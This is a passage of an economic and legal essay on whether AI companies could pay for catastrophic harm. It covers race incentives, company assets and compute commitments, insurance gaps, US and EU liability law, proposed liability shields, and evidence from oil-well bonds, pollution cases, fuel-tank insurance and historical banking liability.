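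### Does a firm with a valuable future grow more careful?

One might expect an AI company to become more careful as it grows more valuable, because it would have more future profits to lose if a catastrophe destroyed it.

Some theoretical work supports this. As Gan summarises it, in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, although hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models firms whose research creates a shared risk, and there firms see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A company might therefore be slow to discover that its rival had stopped holding back.

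Gan's own results are consistent with this. In the main case, the contested prize makes up half of the labs' combined value. If it made up only a quarter, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, which is still about eight times as high as under a common rule.

In the two-firm example, a company worth $5 trillion expects to lose $0.1 trillion from the extra risk. That is ten times the expected loss for the company worth $0.5 trillion, but still less than the $0.4 trillion it gains from speed. A company would hold back only if it were worth at least $20 trillion, or between $18 trillion and $19 trillion if it also counts the chance that a catastrophe takes away the prize.

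The argument also assumes that the company's value is safe if it loses the race. Suppose the company worth $5 trillion would lose half of that by coming second. Winning is then worth $4.5 trillion to it, including the prize, so speed gains it $0.9 trillion while the extra risk still costs it $0.1 trillion. Each dollar of value that depends on winning adds 20 cents to the gain from speed but only 2 cents to its cost. A rise in the company's value therefore makes it more careful only if less than a tenth of the increase depends on winning. A company with a large, secure business outside AI might meet that condition, but one whose whole value depends on having the best AI would not.

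Concern about the catastrophe can even make a company hurry. Tan notes that a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. In the earlier example, a player who rates its own system 90% safe and its rival's 85% safe would value going first at an extra $1.5 trillion, which is 5% of the $30 trillion loss. This exceeds the $1 trillion cost of the system, so the player would go first even if the system earned nothing. A company that considers only its own assets would have little of this incentive, but conscientious executives might have more.

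*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some experimental evidence on whether people in a race respond to what they could lose. Participants, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The researchers capped this chance at 10%, 60% or 90%. In the comparison they had planned in advance, participants chose unsafe development about equally often under the 60% and 90% caps.

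A later exploratory analysis found that the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also encouraged it, while being ahead tended to discourage it. The participants weren't running companies, and the experiment varied the chance of a loss rather than its size. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that having more to lose would make a trailing company careful, and fit the idea that a company with a comfortable lead is freer to be careful.

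A careful leader would reduce the risk much less than a rule that bound every lab. In Gan's main case, if one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

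## What would an AI company have to pay after a catastrophe, and could it pay?

No AI company could pay for a catastrophe as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Just under half of that was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health.

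### What the companies own

Anthropic's accounts are unusually detailed because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). The total, before fees and any spending since September, is about $249 billion, which would cover about 1.6% of a $16 trillion loss.

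OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts. It raised $122 billion in March and reportedly another $15 billion in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year.

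SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June. Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, are older companies with large profits from advertising. The table's cash figures for both companies come from their 2025 results.

| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Market value or latest valuation | Value as a share of $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
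| Anthropic | $249 billion (September cash plus November share sales) | $1.63 trillion (December 2026) | 10% |
| OpenAI | Not published | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | 8% |
| Alphabet | $127 billion (December 2025) | $4 trillion (January 2026) | 25% |
| Meta | $82 billion (December 2025) | $1.7 trillion (December 2025) | 11% |
| SpaceX | Not listed here; raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | 11% |

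On these figures, the five companies together are worth about $10 trillion, but that total counts some wealth twice because the companies own parts of each other. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal, so a disaster that ruined Anthropic would also make Google poorer.

Alphabet could pay more than the others because it has a business that doesn't depend on having the best AI. It made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. But even if victims could take all of its profit at that rate, collecting $16 trillion would take about 120 years. They also might not be able to reach all of Alphabet's wealth. A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so limited liability normally protects it from their debts. Victims would have to show that the parent itself was at fault, or persuade a court to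 pierce the corporate veil.

### Why victims would collect less than the market value

A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and their opinions about those profits can change quickly. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Its market value therefore changed by about $650 billion in eight days, even without a catastrophe. After one, customers might leave and governments might ban the model that caused it.

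The company also could not raise the money by selling new shares, because the victims would take both the buyers' cash and any profits the buyers hoped to share. A bankruptcy court could instead give the victims ownership of the company, but they would get only the value that remained after the disaster.

Other creditors would also want a share. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus $900.9 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing power and related infrastructure, most of it spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year of 30 September, and that Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it doesn't use it. If Anthropic went bankrupt and broke these contracts, the suppliers could claim their losses alongside the victims.

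Suppose a catastrophe causes $1 trillion of harm and Anthropic has $250 billion to pay claims. With no other creditors, victims would get 25 cents in the dollar. If suppliers resold half of the committed capacity at the agreed price and claimed $450 billion for the rest, victims and suppliers would each get about 17 cents in the dollar. If the catastrophe cost $16 trillion, victims would get about 1.5 cents with or without the suppliers' claims. The commitments therefore reduce compensation most when the harm is very large but not vastly more than the company's assets.

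Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that secured lenders collect before accident victims do. Victims can't collect from leased equipment at all, because Anthropic doesn't own it. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of any shortfall when the equipment is sold, up to about $43 billion, but people whom an AI system might injure have no such guarantee.

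Market value is a better guide to deterrence, since it measures what the owners would lose if the company collapsed. But liability adds only part of that deterrence, because a catastrophe could reduce the company's value even if nobody sued. If a company worth $1.6 trillion would lose $1 trillion because customers left and regulators stepped in, a lawsuit could take only the remaining $0.6 trillion from the owners. The fear of losing the business would already give them some reason to take care, but they could not lose more than $1.6 trillion with or without a lawsuit.

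### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that, as AI helps develop new models, progress could outrun the company's ability to test them and make them safe.

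That second danger now looks closer. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic added in an amendment on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which is close to the self-improvement threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has the motive to hurry described in the two-firm example.

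The number of pages is weak evidence of how much danger Anthropic sees. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over a danger the company hid. thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI systems mostly as an ordinary business problem. The warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Limited liability helps explain this, because the price had to reflect the danger to Anthropic but not most of the danger to everyone else.

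### What insurers will cover

Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The industry's size supports this claim. American property and casualty insurers together had roughly $1.1 trillion in capital at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure.

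AI companies seem to hold very little insurance by comparison. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only about 0.002% of $16 trillion.

Some insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks of ordinary size. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which would remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Many businesses still have cover because these clauses are optional, but a developer can no longer assume that an ordinary policy covers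 harm from its models.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance with the early years of insurance against hacking. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded those losses, and eventually they sold separate policies. Insurers already sell some AI policies, so the same may happen again. The comparison is reasonable for faulty advice or leaked data, where many small claims let an insurer learn what to charge. It is much less reassuring about a catastrophe, because insurers would have no useful record of claims until it was too late. A law requiring companies to insure would not create the missing capital either.

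### Would American courts make the company pay?

A company's wealth matters only if a court orders it to pay. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that existing law already exposes careless developers to substantial liability, although nobody can be sure how courts will apply it. Most claims would rest on negligence, so a victim would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

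Duty is the easiest of these to establish when people are physically hurt. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people at risk, including strangers. But American courts usually refuse damages to people who have lost only money. A restaurant that lost its customers in a pandemic would normally have no claim, even against a company found to have negligently started it. The damages would therefore exclude much of the $7.6 trillion of lost output in Cutler and Summers's estimate. Similarly, a cyberattack that stopped payments across the country might cause enormous losses but leave very few people with valid claims.

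To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If a disaster would cause a loss of $16 trillion, a test that lowers the chance of it by one in ten thousand is worth $1.6 billion. A developer would find it hard to justify skipping such a test to save $100 million if victims could prove how much the test would have lowered the risk, but that would be difficult to prove for a kind of accident that has never happened.

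A company can be liable even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs had working radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that skipped testing because its rivals skipped it.

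Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The victim normally has to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm. She gets nothing if the missing test had a 40% chance of revealing the fault, but full damages if it had a 60% chance. This causation defence removed the advantage of negligence in the earlier worked example.

Victims may also not know whose system hurt them, though courts have sometimes helped in such cases. When two hunters fired towards the same man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Summers v. Tice* (1948) that each was liable unless he could prove he had not caused the injury. In 1980 the same court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover from its makers according to each maker's share of the market. Many other states rejected this market-share approach, and it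 suits identical pills better than AI models, which differ from one another.

### When someone else misuses the model

If a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed people, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Courts often accept such an argument when a third person's crime was hard to foresee. They are less likely to accept it when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime, as when a hotel fails to repair the lock on a guest's door and a burglar gets in.

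Developers' own warnings make it hard for them to call misuse unforeseeable. Anthropic's prospectus discussed people using AI to build chemical weapons, and in September the company disclosed that it had blocked research that could have led to biological ones, according to Boston 25 News. These disclosures help protect Anthropic against investors' claims that it hid the danger, but they would also help victims show that it knew. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable precautions, or that the terrorist would have found the same information elsewhere.

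Victims can sometimes avoid having to prove carelessness by claiming that a product was defective. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the death of a 14-year-old boy. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot counts as a product. Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, would be even simpler for victims, but courts have applied it to few activities.

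*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers before any disaster has happened, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own. Such an order would work even against a company too poor to pay damages. But courts usually want evidence of a specific and fairly immediate danger before they forbid an activity, and these plaintiffs are asking them to halt the main work of an industry.

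### The new European rules

A European victim will often have an easier case. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Victims must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier to establish:

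- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim would find it excessively hard to prove because the technology is complex. The victim must still show that it is likely, and the company can try to prove otherwise.
- A company can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to another person whose actions also contributed to the harm.

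The third rule would weaken the argument that the terrorist was to blame, but only if the model itself was defective. A court would have to decide how much resistance to misuse the public is entitled to expect from an AI model.

The EU's 1985 rules let countries cap a company's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more. The new directive drops that option but still leaves large gaps. It protects individuals, not businesses, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company can also normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can limit this defence. The defence could matter a good deal for AI, since developers often don't know why a model behaves as it does.

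### The fight over liability shields

Legislators can also reduce what companies owe. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, a bill to protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The protection would apply only if the developer had published reports on safety and transparency and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill and backed a rival, SB 3261, which dealt with developers' safety plans and contained no such protection.

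Under the liability shield in SB 3444, a developer whose carelessness injured 5,000 people could have escaped the ordinary lawsuits it would have faced for injuring 50. The shield would not have covered recklessness, but that means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The bill therefore proposed to remove liability for the disasters where liability is already weakest because a developer's assets are limited.

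Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish details of how their models work. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings.

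Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made one of the more careful arguments for a liability shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He doubts that judges and juries can set good technical standards for a technology that changes so quickly and has so many uses. He proposes that governments authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

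The earlier worked example shows when such a bargain would make people safer. The company in it has assets of $1,000 billion and spends $23 billion on care when it has no shield. If a catastrophe would destroy $600 billion of its value even without lawsuits, a shield granted in return for published reports alone would leave it with that $600 billion to lose. Its spending on care would fall to about $18 billion, and the risk of a catastrophe would rise from 1% to about 1.7%.

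Suppose the company could get the shield only by spending $30 billion on care. It would accept, because the extra safety and the freedom from lawsuits would together be worth slightly more to it than the extra cost. The risk would fall to 0.5%. If the certifying body required only $20 billion, the company would also accept, but the risk would be about 1.4%, which is higher than without the shield.

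Ball's proposal therefore depends on how strict the certifying bodies are. They would earn their income from the developers they certify, and a developer could switch to a more lenient body. Ball answers that the government could revoke the licence of a body that did its job badly. That might be enough for frequent small failures, which would show up in a body's record, but catastrophes are rare, so the records of a lax body and a strict one could look the same for years.

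A shield also has drawbacks not included in the arithmetic. Victims of a disaster would lose even the few cents in the dollar that the company could have paid. They would also lose much of their power to make the company hand over internal documents, which is often how the public learns what a company knew about a danger.

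## What happened in other industries when owners' liability changed?

Companies have generally taken less care after the law protected their owners or managers from losses, and more care after they had to guarantee payment in advance. The evidence, from factories, oil wells, fuel tanks and banks, supports Shavell's prediction about the direction of the effect. It is much less useful for estimating the effect's size for AI, because these industries caused harm often, and on a scale that people could measure and usually insure.

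### Factories whose parents gained protection

In 1998 the US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Before the ruling, when a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions made its parent pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that a parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting site itself or if a court pierced the corporate veil.

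Courts in the rest of the country already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little there. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They followed plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and about half of the plants were in regions where parents gained protection. Their main comparisons were between plants with the same parent and between plants that released the same chemical, so neither a parent's general troubles nor a new use for one chemical could explain the results.

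Ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, rose by 5% to 9% in the regions where parent companies gained protection from liability, relative to other regions. For plants with publicly traded parents, it rose by about 17%. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling. A local boom or a change in attitudes to pollution is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase.

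The plants took less care, becoming 16% to 35% less likely to report improvements to their production processes, such as better equipment, but their output and employment hardly changed. Akey and Appel explain that preventing ground pollution mostly requires equipment that a plant pays for upfront, so the money it saves by not buying the equipment doesn't depend on how much it produces.

The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores. That fits the theory, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency cost them less. If so, the ruling reduced what victims could collect from both the subsidiary and the parent.

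Executives' pay also seems to have mattered. The increase came from companies whose top executives gained more when the share price became more volatile, as holders of stock options do. How much their pay depended on the share price itself made little difference. This suggests that an AI executive with many ordinary shares may respond less to legal protection than one with many options. But the plants in these narrower comparisons also differed in other ways, and Akey and Appel advise treating the results with caution.

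The main result also has weaknesses. Factories report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can punish false reports. Nearly 85% of the entries show no ground pollution, and the percentages describe changes in a logarithm, so they don't translate directly into tons of waste. Other laws still regulated waste at working factories, so the 5% to 9% figure measures the effect of removing one layer of liability from companies that still faced regulation. An AI company that faced little regulation might respond more strongly.

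The decision interpreted a pollution law but drew on ordinary company law. A parent company could appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable for its toxic sites. If courts applied similar reasoning to AI, Alphabet or SpaceX could supervise a subsidiary closely without having to pay for its disasters.

Other research on companies in financial trouble is less consistent. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found that distressed companies gambled at other people's expense, but also work by Andrade and Kaplan, by Gilje, and by Gormley and Matsa that does not fit this pattern. Brander and Lewis expected managers who fear for their jobs to be cautious, which may explain the exceptions.

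### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A company can also protect itself from liability without any change in the law, by having a smaller company do its dangerous work. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined this practice in work that exposes people to substances that make them ill many years later. By the time the illness appears, a small company may have closed or spent its money, while a large one would still be there to sue.

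Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made it more attractive for companies to separate hazardous tasks from their other assets. Ringleb and Wiggins link these changes to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that companies were doing this. Their evidence is less direct than a comparison of similar factories under different rules. Small companies enter an industry for many reasons, and the United States also introduced new workplace safety and environmental laws in those years. A large firm might also hire a specialist to handle a dangerous chemical because the specialist is better at it, rather than to avoid liability.

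The same manoeuvre would be hard to use for training an advanced AI model. A company without much capital can clean tanks or remove asbestos, but it can't easily get the computing power that training requires. Risk would be easier to move once a model is in use. A developer could license its model to small firms that run it with few safeguards and have little money to pay claims if it caused harm. The developer would still face claims over its own carelessness.

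### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence on guarantees comes from Texas, where four-fifths of oil and gas producers earned less than about $1.05 million a year between 1996 and 2002. Producers must plug wells they stop using, because open wells can pollute groundwater and leak methane. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well. A small producer with several worn-out wells could owe more than it owned, so it had a reason to go bankrupt and abandon the wells.

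In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to provide a financial guarantee. Most bought a bond, under which another company promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the producer doesn't plug its wells. The bond company charges more for a producer with few assets or a poor safety record. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them. The table shows the share of producers already operating before 1997 that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

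| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as bonds became compulsory | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule hardly affected the largest producers, which could already pay for their wells. Some small producers that left in 2002 might have left soon afterwards anyway, which would help explain why fewer left in 2003. Even so, the companies that left included the producers with the worst environmental records, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

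Larger firms with better records produced most of the oil and gas that departing firms would have produced. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. The smallest four-fifths of producers produced about 5% less once they had bonds. Some of the lost output may have come from wells that cost society more than they were worth.

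Environmental damage fell sharply. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by nearly a quarter. Boomhower also found that blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

Blowouts are the closest of these harms to a catastrophe, but the evidence on them is weaker than on abandoned wells. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so the figure describes the whole state and does not show whether small firms became safer. He also counts the improvement from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any producer needed a new bond. Producers may have been trying to build a good record before they had to buy a bond, or the improvement may have had another cause.

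Boomhower therefore compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51%. The share of departing producers that abandoned any wells fell by 4.6 percentage points, almost identical to the fall in the Texas figures alone. Other changes to Texas rules around this time were mostly procedural. The two states differ in some ways, and Louisiana's records are less detailed, but a national trend is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

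### Why Texas still has abandoned wells

The bonds did not permanently solve the problem. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the cost of plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells in Texas has reached a record $202 million and taxpayers are paying more of it.

A bond gives its seller a reason to monitor a producer only up to the sum the seller has promised to pay. If that sum is too small, the producer is still judgment-proof for the rest. Texas law set the bond amounts, and McFarland, an oil and gas lawyer, noted during a later review of the regulator that nobody had revised them since 1991. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them the bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

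Producers can also sell wells before they have to pay to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells with little revenue were especially likely to be sold, and to go to firms with less revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after a sale but were less likely to be plugged. A wish to avoid the cost of plugging explains this difference. Some buyers may also provide a useful service by specialising in running old wells cheaply, but that alone does not explain why they plug fewer of them.

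Ordinary sales often move old wells from financially strong producers to weak ones, whereas Texas's bond requirement moved wells in the opposite direction. A guarantee for AI systems would need to deal with the same problem. An old model may still be dangerous after its developer has stopped earning much from it, and a sale or licence could pass it to someone who can't pay for the damage it causes.

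### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak and contaminate drinking water. Since 1988, US federal rules have required most owners to show that they could pay for a leak. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that owners could buy private insurance covering at least $1 million per leak or join a state fund with comparable cover. Michigan chose private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept state programmes.

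*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) uses 14 years of records from individual sites to estimate that replacing a state fund with private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage. Private insurers rewarded owners for closing or replacing the tanks most likely to leak.

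Someone other than the owner paid for the cleanup under both systems, so the study tests whether the price of cover gives owners a reason to be careful, not whether liability is better than no liability. It supports Shavell's point that insurance can improve care if the insurer can see how careful a customer is. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material, and can tell from thousands of earlier leaks which tanks are dangerous.

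Comparing a few states has limits, because their tanks, soil and inspectors may differ. Some of the measured decline in leaks could also be a decline in reporting, since fuel can leak underground for a long time before anyone notices, and an owner who fears a higher premium may be slower to report it. But owners replaced old tanks, which gives a physical reason for leaks to fall.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why approaches other than insurance work poorly for small tank owners. A fine after a leak doesn't deter an owner who would go bankrupt before paying it. A rule requiring safer tanks doesn't work if the regulator has too few inspectors to visit every site. An insurer, however, collects its premium before the leak and can refuse cover to an owner who won't show that the tank is safe.

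The savings average roughly $130,000 per leak, far below the required $1 million of cover, so insurance could pay for a typical leak in full. AI policies now available would cover only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so even a perfectly informed insurer would charge for only that part.

### Banks whose shareholders could be charged twice

Before the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. Someone who held shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose that investment when the bank failed, and then owe up to another $1,000 to its creditors.

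Esty (1998) found that banks under stricter versions of this rule held fewer risky assets than banks under looser ones, and were less likely to add more when their finances weakened. Grossman (2001) compared states with and without double liability and found that banks under it took less risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the one in Texas, because states chose their banking laws and may have done so partly in response to the condition of their banks.

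Grossman's result implies that shareholders' promise to pay a second time is worth little if they have lost their other wealth too. A national catastrophe caused by AI would hurt most of their investments at once. The promise would be more reliable after an accident that ruined one AI company but left the rest of the economy intact.

### Bankers who married at the right time

Managers can influence risk more than shareholders do, and nineteenth-century marriage laws in New England provide an unusual test of how managers' liability affects their risk-taking. These laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after the law passed. A banker who married later therefore had less family property at stake if his bank failed than one who married before the law.

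*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers married before or after a law that shielded some family property from creditors. Banks whose managers married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law protected the most property.

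The bankers' personal stake is a more convincing explanation than inexperience. Men who married after a law may have been younger or less experienced, which could have made them worse bankers, but inexperience alone would not explain why the effect grew with the amount of protected property. The banks were small, however, and operated without the federal deposit insurance that exists today.

Making managers liable could do harm if it deterred them from worthwhile investments. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect in a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Manufacturers were more likely to use steam power, which was expensive to install, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the law protected those banks' presidents, which depended on when they had married. The extra risks that protected bankers took apparently did not help local industry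 to modernise, at least in this respect.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI executives to bear more personal risk without stopping useful research. But steam engines were an established technology by 1870, and bankers could refuse reckless loans and still make sensible ones. AI executives may find it much harder to separate the dangerous part of a project from the valuable part.

### Large companies that resemble small ones

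Although AI companies are much larger than a Texas producer with a handful of wells, a $16 trillion catastrophe would leave Anthropic less able to cover its liabilities than a producer that could pay to plug only one in ten of its wells. If a faulty product injured a few hundred people, Anthropic would be more like the large producers, which were barely affected by the bond requirement.

Texas's rule reduced damage partly by moving production to companies that could pay. A similar rule for AI might push smaller developers out, but even the richer companies that took over their work couldn't cover a $16 trillion loss. The rule could still help by leaving fewer competitors in the race, though it would help less if the remaining companies were closely matched.

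None of these industries offered a prize like the one AI companies hope for. A petrol station owner who spends a month replacing a tank does not risk permanently losing the whole market to a rival. In the earlier two-firm example, doubling what a company could lose would raise its expected cost of going fast to only $0.02 trillion, far below the $0.4 trillion gain. A change in liability large enough to make a factory buy better equipment might therefore have no effect on an AI company's decision to race.

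It would also take far too long to learn whether a rule worked. The fuel-tank study covered thousands of leaks. If AI companies together ran a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a rule cut that risk by a fifth, it would prevent one catastrophe every 500 years on average. American law has long required nuclear operators to carry insurance, and the effect of that rule is hard to measure for the same reason. Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as security breaches and skipped tests, but these would show whether a rule reduced the risk of catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both. Violations and blowouts did fall together in Texas, which offers some hope, although both were familiar dangers in the same industry.

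## Does limited liability matter if the harm is human extinction?

Limited liability makes almost no difference to whether a company risks human extinction. It protects owners from claims, and after extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim or pay it. Something other than the fear of claims, such as the owners' wish to stay alive, would have to restrain a company from taking this risk.

### How the answer changes with the size of the harm

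Suppose a company has assets of $1 trillion and its owners have another $4 trillion between them. The table shows the most that victims could collect.

| Harm | With limited liability | Without limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | All of it | All of it |
| $4 trillion | $1 trillion (25%) | All of it |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion (2%) | $5 trillion (10%) |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing |

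Limited liability doesn't matter for the smallest harm, because the company can pay for it. For a $4 trillion harm, it is the only obstacle to full compensation, because the owners have enough money but the law stops victims from collecting it. For a $50 trillion harm, victims would lose at least nine-tenths of what the company owed them, with or without limited liability.

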